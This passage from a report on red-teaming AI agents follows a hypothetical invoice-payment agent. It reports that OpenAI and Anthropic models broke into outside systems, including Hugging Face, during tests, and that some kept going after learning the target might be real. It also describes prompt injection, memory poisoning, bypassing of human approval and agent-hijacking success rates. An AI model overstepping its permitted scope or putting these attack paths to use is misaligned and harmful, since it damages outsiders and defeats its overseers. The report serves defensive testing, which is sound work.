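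- **Check the isolation.** Telling a model that it has no internet access doesn't disconnect it. Testers need to try the connections themselves, including indirect ones through shared services. OpenAI now requires two independent layers of network isolation for high-risk tests.
- **State the scope.** Anthropic thinks its models probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the instructions had said which systems were in scope. But instructions lose force. In replays of the Mythos 5 incident, a reminder of the scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the latest message, and 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier.
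- **Let the agent give up.** Anthropic replayed the internal model's run after adding a command for ending an impossible task without penalty. The model used it every time within four turns of finding that its target had gone.
- **Give someone the duty to stop the test.** OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in June, but the test continued. If its researchers are alerted and can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity.

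The invoice company could test its own agent with a fake bank, invented account numbers and supplier names that match no real business. An ordinary test copy could still email a real supplier if it were connected to the real mail system.

### Outsiders who never agreed to a test

Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test and reported the attack to the police. Safety filters on commercial AI models blocked requests containing the attacker's commands, so the people analysing the attack used a model with downloadable weights on their own computers instead. In Anthropic's first three incidents, the two organisations that the company had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed the intrusions.

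It isn't clear what a developer owes such outsiders. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive saw no malicious intent, but the case is likely to raise questions about liability and disclosure. The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill introduced on July 23, would require developers to report certain serious events, but only those outside red-teaming and other structured testing, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. A developer might therefore not have to report a test that harms an outsider.

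The invoice company's threat model should therefore list suppliers, banks and anyone else its agent can reach as parties the agent might harm. For each one, it should record how the company would notice the harm and whom the company would call.

### Alignment or isolation

McKerchar's post for the security company Sophos, *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, treats both the OpenAI and Anthropic cases as containment failures, in which the outcome still depends on familiar security measures. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents. But the models may also have been at fault, because a better-behaved model might have stopped even with the connection open.

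One way to separate the explanations is to change what the model knows and see whether it continues. Anthropic did this by replaying parts of the incidents with edited evidence:

| Model | What the researchers added | How often the model still acted against the target |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the target forbidding access | 23%, mostly just reading |
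| Opus 4.7 | A message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Stronger evidence that the internet was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | An explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet | 0%, though 22% of replays looked for a simulated way to publish the package |

Opus 4.7 seems to have been wrong mainly about whether it had permission, so clearer instructions might have prevented its attack. Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to excuse, because the stronger evidence raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88% but made it no less likely to proceed. Anthropic was encouraged in July by the internal model's decision to stop, but that model stopped in only 5.5% of replays from the same point.

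These rates are rough. Each replay began partway through a run that the model had already taken off course, and other models graded most of the results. Anthropic also evaluated its own products, though it has arranged for METR, an independent research organisation, to investigate.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and the model still took unauthorised actions, so an accidental connection caused by misconfiguration can't explain them.

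Another approach keeps the environment the same and changes the training. Anthropic left some exercises out of Mythos 5's training, including ones that rewarded a model for accepting that a task was impossible, and now considers this a mistake. A version trained with a broader set of such exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. This is fairly direct evidence that training matters, although it comes from only 12 simulated scenarios.

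OpenAI's case is also hard to blame on configuration alone, since its agents exploited unknown flaws and many knew they were acting outside the task. OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned. But the setting mattered there too, as the tendency to compromise outside systems fell more than a hundredfold in preliminary tests with the instructions and software from OpenAI's public coding product.

For a test, isolation is the more dependable remedy because it can work whatever the model believes. The invoice company can't isolate its working agent in the same way because the agent needs access to the mailbox and the bank. The company can restrict payments to registered accounts and keep other people's passwords out of reach, but it still depends on the model's judgement for everything those limits allow.

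## How red teams plan, run and score tests of agents, 2025 to 2026

The finished invoice agent reads email from strangers, pays suppliers without approval, keeps notes and takes advice from two other agents. It might also misuse its access with no attacker involved. A red team with a few weeks can't try every combination of these features, so it has to choose what to test first. It also has to decide what will count as a failure.

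### Ten steps from scope to retest

OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, an online guide from one of OWASP's projects, describes a general procedure in eight steps. Divided a little more finely, it gives ten steps for the invoice agent:

1. Set the scope. The company and the team agree which version of the system to test, for how long, and who can stop the test. The test copy has the same model, instructions, tools and permissions as the working agent, but it connects to a fake bank and can't reach real suppliers.
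2. List the assets and the outcomes the company won't accept. Each outcome should be specific enough to check, such as "money reaches an account that no employee has confirmed".
3. List the actors. These include a thief, a dishonest supplier, whoever runs the exchange-rate server, a careless employee and the agent itself.
4. Make an inventory of components and permissions, including the agent's notes, the shared payments guide and every credential.
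5. Mark the trust boundaries. Text crosses one when it arrives from the mailbox, the rates server, another agent or a note saved in an earlier session.
6. Draw the attack paths from each boundary to each unacceptable outcome.
7. Rank the paths by the harm they could do, how hard that harm is to undo, and how easily somebody could use them.
8. Test the paths over whole tasks, from the first email to the bank's record of the payment.
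9. Report what happened, how often and under what conditions, and list the paths nobody tested.
10. Retest after the fixes, and check that the agent can still do its ordinary work.

OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to confirm that each safeguard works under normal conditions before they attack it. Suppose a tester presses the invoice agent's off-switch during an attack and a payment still goes out. If nobody had tested the switch beforehand, the team couldn't tell whether the attack defeated it or it had never worked.

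The eighth step takes the most care. An agent that ignores one malicious email may obey the tenth in a series, so testers should test single messages and long exchanges separately. They should also deliver the malicious text by the route a real attacker would use, with the usual filters switched on. When an agent searches stored documents, OWASP AI Exchange recommends planting the text in some documents that rank low in the results as well as in one that is certain to rank first.

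Test results for agents are also hard to reproduce. Baek and colleagues point out that the same model and prompt can lead to different actions if the memory or a tool's reply has changed. The team therefore needs to record the model and tool versions, the permissions, the initial contents of the memory, how the agents were arranged and a full log of each run.

### The OWASP and Cloud Security Alliance guides

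Two guides from 2025 cover much of this work. OWASP (2025) published its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* in January. Huang (2025) led the *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide*, which the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, released in May. They differ mainly in how much of the procedure they cover:

| | OWASP | Cloud Security Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | All generative AI, with a short part on agents | Agents only |
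| Structure | Four phases: the model, the safeguards around it, the whole system, and its use by people and other agents | Twelve categories of threat |
| Harms | Security failures, plus bias, toxic content and misinformation | Mostly security failures |
| Threat model | Part of the work | Out of scope |
| Ranking and repair | Risk analysis with recommended fixes | Mostly left to other documents |
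| Instructions for testers | Short lists of techniques | Detailed steps, some with example prompts |

The guides complement each other. Huang refers readers to OWASP for tests of models, and the OWASP AI Exchange helped to produce the Cloud Security Alliance's guide. That guide has plenty of tests but no method for deciding which ones matter. The other helps a company make a sensible plan, but a company using it alone would have to invent most of its agent tests.

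In Huang's category "checker out of the loop", testers push the system past a limit, then suppress or delay the alert that should reach a person, and record whether the system tries another channel or stops safely. The invoice company could block the alert email and have the test copy make an unusually large payment. Another test gives an agent extra permissions for one task and checks whether it can still use them afterwards.

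The example prompts are less useful for the invoice company. The prompts for hijacking an agent's controls are mostly blunt orders to skip an approval or keep administrator rights. A model that refuses such an order from a user might still follow a subtler instruction in a supplier's email, so testers would need to write their own versions.

OWASP recommends an "assumed breach" test for systems that are deeply integrated into a business. The team starts with control of one component and sees how far it can get, as in the earlier test that begins by taking over the dispute agent. This saves the time needed to break in, but doesn't show how hard that would be.

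A newer OWASP manual covers agents in more depth. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, describes its eight phases, one of which tests whether an attack can persist beyond a single session and gain further powers. For every attack that works, the team supplies a way to detect it and adds the attack to a set of tests that are rerun after each update. OWASP released the manual for public comment in the summer of 2026, so the details may change.

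### The full threat model for the invoice agent

The table below applies the procedure to the complete agent. The program that compares account numbers with the supplier's record is in place, but the agent can still edit that record. In the last column, a test of the model alone means sending text to the model and judging its replies, without the company's tools, memory or staff.

| Entry point | Path | Level of weakness | Harm | Can the company undo it? | Test | Evidence of success | Test of the model alone |
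|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's question | The model gives a wrong due date | Model | The company pays late | Yes, for a fee | Ask about 200 invoices with known dates | Wrong dates in the replies | Finds it |
| Supplier's email | The agent changes the supplier's record, then pays | Model and software | A thief gets the money | Seldom | Email a false account number, then a genuine invoice | The fake bank shows a payment to the testers | Finds only that the model obeys the email |
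| Supplier's email | The agent saves a false note and uses it in a later session | Model and software | A thief gets the money | Seldom | Plant the note, delete the email and start a new session | The later payment follows the note | Misses it |
| Supplier's complaint | The dispute agent reports a settlement, and the invoice agent lifts the hold | Software | The company overpays | If the supplier agrees | Send a complaint that claims a settlement | The hold disappears and the payment leaves | Misses it |
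| Exchange-rate server | A tool description makes the agent send prices to the server | Model and software | Suppliers' prices leak | No | Add an instruction to a copy of the server | An invented price appears in the server's log | Misses it |
| Chat window | The browser loads an image whose address contains private text | Software | Private data leaks | No | Get the agent to show an image address with a marked phrase | The phrase reaches the testers' server | Misses it |
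| Mailbox credential | A thief with the key deletes mail in every shared inbox | Software | Orders and complaints vanish | If there is a backup | Use the key directly, without the model | A test message disappears from another inbox | Misses it |
| Flood of email | The agents keep passing tasks to one another | Software | Suppliers wait, and computing costs rise | Partly | Send 5,000 test invoices | A genuine invoice misses its due date | Misses it |
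| Manager's deadline | The agent alters due dates to meet it | Model and socio-technical | Records are false, and suppliers wait | If the log keeps the old dates | Set a deadline the agent can't meet | Dates change in the database | May show the tendency |
| Agent's daily summary | An employee trusts it and doesn't read the log | Socio-technical | Nobody notices a wrong payment in time to recall it | Seldom | Plant errors in 20 summaries | Employees don't report them | Misses it |
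| Off-switch | The stop command depends on the model obeying it | Model and software | Payments continue after an alarm | Seldom | Press it halfway through a batch | The fake bank receives another payment | Misses it |

A test of the model alone would find one of these eleven problems and part of two others. The count depends on how the table divides the problems, because a team could list dozens of kinds of wrong answer separately. But the eight that the test would miss entirely include most of the ways to lose money or leak data.

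This fits the experience of Russel Van Tuyl, who runs testing services at the security firm SpecterOps. In *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths* (2026), he reports that his teams mostly find old mistakes, such as credentials that allow far more than they should. He regards prompt injection as the main new element and compares it to social engineering, because the tester looks for persuasive wording. Van Tuyl gives no counts, and his firm sells this kind of test, but Microsoft's red team also found that some of its attacks could appear only in tests of the whole system.

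The invoice company should probably start by testing the two emails that lead to a theft, because any outsider can send one and the money rarely comes back. It should also test the off-switch early, because that test takes only a few minutes and the company will need the switch if any other test reveals a problem in the working agent.

### Microsoft's forecast and a year of tests

Microsoft has tried to predict agents' failures and then check the predictions. In April 2025 its red team published a taxonomy of the ways agents can fail. Microsoft drew on its own early tests, then refined the list with teams across the company and through interviews with outside developers. The taxonomy separates security failures, such as a loss of confidentiality, from safety failures, which harm users or society. It also separates failures unique to agents from older ones that agents make more likely or more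 serious.

Version 2 followed in June 2026, after 12 months of tests on working agents. It added seven categories:

| New category | How it could happen at the invoice company |
|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A plugin arrives with instructions hidden in its description |
| Goal hijacking | An email presents a payment to a thief as part of clearing the month's invoices |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | The dispute agent claims the finance manager's authority |
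| Visual attack on a computer-use agent | The agent operates the bank's website by reading the screen, and tiny text in a scanned invoice directs it |
| Session context contamination | Several emails in one day make a new account number seem expected |
| MCP or plugin abuse | The exchange-rate server changes how the agent uses the payment tool |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent tells a stranger what tools it has and when it asks for approval |

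Several of these categories reflect changes in the products more than errors in the forecast. Agents that operate a screen had moved from research into ordinary use, and MCP had become the usual way to connect tools.

Version 1's broad predictions were fairly accurate. Microsoft reports that getting around human approval was the failure its testers exploited most consistently. Indirect prompt injection was the most reliable way in, and testers often combined it with memory poisoning. Version 1 had classed all three as older failures that agents make worse, not as failures unique to agents. A team that concentrated on failures unique to agents would therefore have given too little attention to the ones Microsoft's testers used most.

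Microsoft describes frequencies only in words, such as "high" and "very high", and doesn't give the number of tests or the share in which each failure occurred. It says experience proved some of the predictions wrong, but its summary doesn't name them. The tests reflect the products the red team chose and the attacks its members liked to try, so another company's ranking could be quite different. Microsoft suggests using the taxonomy instead to ask whether each failure could happen in a given system, under what conditions, and whether anything would detect or prevent it.

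### AgentDojo and the CAISI experiments

Measured attack success rates depend just as much on which attacks the testers try. The clearest early demonstration used AgentDojo, a public benchmark that researchers at ETH Zurich released in 2024. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, Slack messages and a bank. Each security case pairs a user's task with an attacker's. For example, a user might ask the agent to summarise a file that contains text telling it to email a stranger. A program checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's task.

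In January 2025, CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reported tests of an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. AgentDojo's best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time in the workspace setting. Testers from CAISI and its British counterpart then developed attacks for this model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time.

The testers developed the new attacks on one random set of user tasks and measured them on another, so the attacks are unlikely to have merely fitted the details of a few tasks. The attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need to know much about a company's system. The model is now two years old, and current ones resist such attacks far better. The gap between 11% and 81% still matters, because a company that had relied on the older attacks would have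 badly underestimated its risk.

### Why 25 attempts gave 80%

CAISI also measured how repeated attempts affect an attack's success rate. It used five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. A single attempt succeeded 57% of the time on average. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80%.

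The earlier formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, gives a much higher success rate than the measured 80%. With a single-attempt success rate of *p* = 0.57 and *k* = 25 attempts, the chance of failing every time would be less than one in a billion, but the measured rate was 20%.

The calculation fails because it applies one average to tasks that differ. Suppose the five tasks had these invented success rates, and attempts at each task really were independent:

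| Task | One attempt | At least one success in 25 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 100% |
| B | 90% | 100% |
| C | 60% | 100% |
| D | 40% | 100% |
| E | 0% | 0% |
| **Average** | **57%** | **80%** |

Both averages match CAISI's, though the real rates were probably less tidy. The correct calculation raises each task's own rate to its 25-attempt value and only then takes the average over the *m* tasks:

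(1/*m*) Σ [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵏ]

This is never higher than the result of averaging first. Attempts at a single task may not be independent either. CAISI repeated the same attacks, so the attempts differed only through randomness in the model's output. A model that reliably recognises a particular text will probably refuse it every time. A real attacker would change the text after each failure, as CAISI's testers did when they raised the rate from 11% to 81%.

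The company should therefore estimate the success rate for each of its own attack paths. If an emailed attack on the payment path works 10% of the time and attempts are independent, 25 emails give the thief a 93% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁵). If the true rate is zero, sending more emails doesn't raise the thief's chance of success.

Later tests with other models and tasks show the same two effects. In Gray Swan's test of Claude Opus 4.5, the attack success rate levelled off well below what would be expected if attempts were independent. Adaptive attacks by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke most of the published defences they tested, despite the low attack success rates reported for those defences.

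### What a success rate leaves out

An attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, but studies define that goal differently. Baek and colleagues distinguish three levels. In model compromise, the malicious text changes the model's response. In agent compromise, it changes the agent's goal, plan or chosen action. System impact is a harmful change that someone can verify outside the agent.

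Suppose testers send the invoice agent 200 malicious emails. In 30 cases the agent's summary repeats the false account number, in 12 the agent asks to change the supplier's record, and in three the fake bank receives a payment. The success rate is 15%, 6% or 1.5%, depending on which outcome counts as success. The company mostly cares about the last figure, but engineers can use the first two to see where attacks stopped. If the bank's software blocked the other nine requests, similar attacks could succeed if the company changed banks.

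The average success rate across tasks also doesn't reflect how serious each success is. CAISI found that attacks leading to mass theft of data succeeded less often than most, but each success would do far more damage than an unwanted email. Running a malicious program was both likely to succeed and highly damaging, since it could lead to many further attacks.

An attack's success rate also leaves out the effort it takes. A 5% rate is more serious if a stranger can copy the attack from the internet than if experts need a month to write it. OWASP AI Exchange recommends assuming that attackers already know the published attacks. Testers can automatically reword an attack to see whether it still gets past the filters, but because such tools are widely available, a filter that catches most rewordings mainly stops casual attackers.

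The tests across sessions showed that persistence also matters. An attack that succeeds once and leaves a false note may do more harm than one that succeeds five times and leaves nothing. Under OWASP AI Exchange's approach, a system can pass even though an attack worked, if an alert led to a quick enough response. An alert after ten minutes would be quick enough for payments that wait until the next afternoon, but not for leaked prices.

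Most seriously, a rate covers only the paths somebody tested. If the team tested six of the 11 paths in the table and none of its attacks worked, it would still know nothing about the other five. OWASP AI Exchange therefore calls for teams to set minimum coverage in advance and report untested areas as findings. Public benchmarks won't make up for the untested paths at the invoice company, because ten of the 11 benchmarks that Baek and colleagues reviewed test only single agents.

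Testing of defences is also incomplete. Truong-Le and colleagues reviewed published attacks and found 660 cases in which a source linked a particular safeguard to a particular attack. Researchers had directly assessed only 278 of these (42%). A company therefore needs to test the safeguards it installs, even those that several papers recommend.

The size of a retest depends on the kind of fix. Suppose an attack worked in 12 of 60 runs before the company retrained the agent's filter, and in none of 60 afterwards. The true rate could still be as high as 4.9%, because at that rate 60 attacks in a row would fail about one time in twenty. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 runs without a success. If the company had instead removed the agent's permission to edit supplier records, a few direct requests using the agent's credential would show whether it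 still allowed edits.

### Testing by experts, programs and crowds

Running an attack 300 times is best automated. One widely used tool for this is Microsoft's open-source Python Risk Identification Toolkit (PyRIT). Testers supply a set of attacks and a goal. PyRIT sends the attacks to a model, rewrites them when the model refuses, uses another model to score the replies, and logs everything. Companies can run it automatically whenever they update a model.

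The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) found that PyRIT is much less useful for testing the rest of an agent than for testing its model. PyRIT doesn't natively represent an agent's memory, permissions or tool calls, so testers have to describe them in the prompt. For instance, testers can use it to tell a model that its temporary administrator role has ended and then ask it to open a restricted file. If the model agrees, PyRIT can record a failure even though the real system would have blocked the request. A more dangerous error occurs when the model refuses and the test passes, but the old credential still works in the real system.

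Human experts are better at finding these problems. They can read the code, try a credential directly and combine several small faults into one attack. But they are slow and expensive, and their results depend on who is on the team.

Crowds bring more variety, but not as much as their size suggests. Participants in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena successfully attacked every model, but a few people had a disproportionate influence on the results, as in Anthropic's 2022 exercise. A crowd also needs a target it can safely attack and a rule for judging success, so crowdsourcing suits a public model much better than a company's payment system.

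These comparisons come from separate exercises with different targets and budgets, so we can't tell from them which method finds the most flaws per dollar. The division of work for the invoice company is still fairly clear. Experts should find the attack paths and write the first working attacks, and a program should repeat and vary those attacks and rerun them after every update. The company can leave testing by crowds to the developers of its model.

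### Numerical risk scores

After a test, many organisations score the problems to decide which to fix first. A common method rates severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. Scores make a long list manageable and make it easier to compare the system before and after a fix. To produce them, people also have to state assumptions that others can challenge. The earlier calculation of expected losses was useful because it put wrong payments ahead of deleted invoices once the company allowed for what it could recover.

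The main objection is that the inputs are often guesses. Honest mistakes may happen at a fairly stable rate, but the likelihood of an attack changes when somebody publishes a new technique or notices that the company pays without approval. In the earlier example, such a change made the expected loss from wrong payments five times as large, and a red team would struggle to say which figure was right.

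Multiplying severity by likelihood can also rank findings in the wrong order. Wrong due dates might score 2 for severity and 4 for likelihood, giving 8. A theft through a changed supplier record might score 5 and 1, giving 5. The company would fix the dates first, although the theft could cost it far more. OWASP AI Exchange warns against dismissing rare but high-impact outcomes because testers seldom saw them.

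Agents are also harder to score because the harm often comes from a combination of components. The mailbox, the records tool and the payment tool might each look like a minor risk when scored separately, but together they let a stranger redirect a payment. Scores should therefore apply to whole attack paths. OWASP AI Exchange lists four things to consider for each finding: how much the agent can do by itself, whether the effect persists between sessions, whether it can spread to other agents and whether anyone can reverse it. It gives no weights for combining them, and any weights would be partly a matter of judgement.

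The invoice company can avoid the worst of these problems by keeping its unacceptable outcomes out of the scoring. Any path that a tester has followed to a payment into an unconfirmed account needs a fix before the agent goes back to work. The company can score the other paths with ranges instead of single numbers. If two ranges overlap widely, it might as well start with the cheaper fix.
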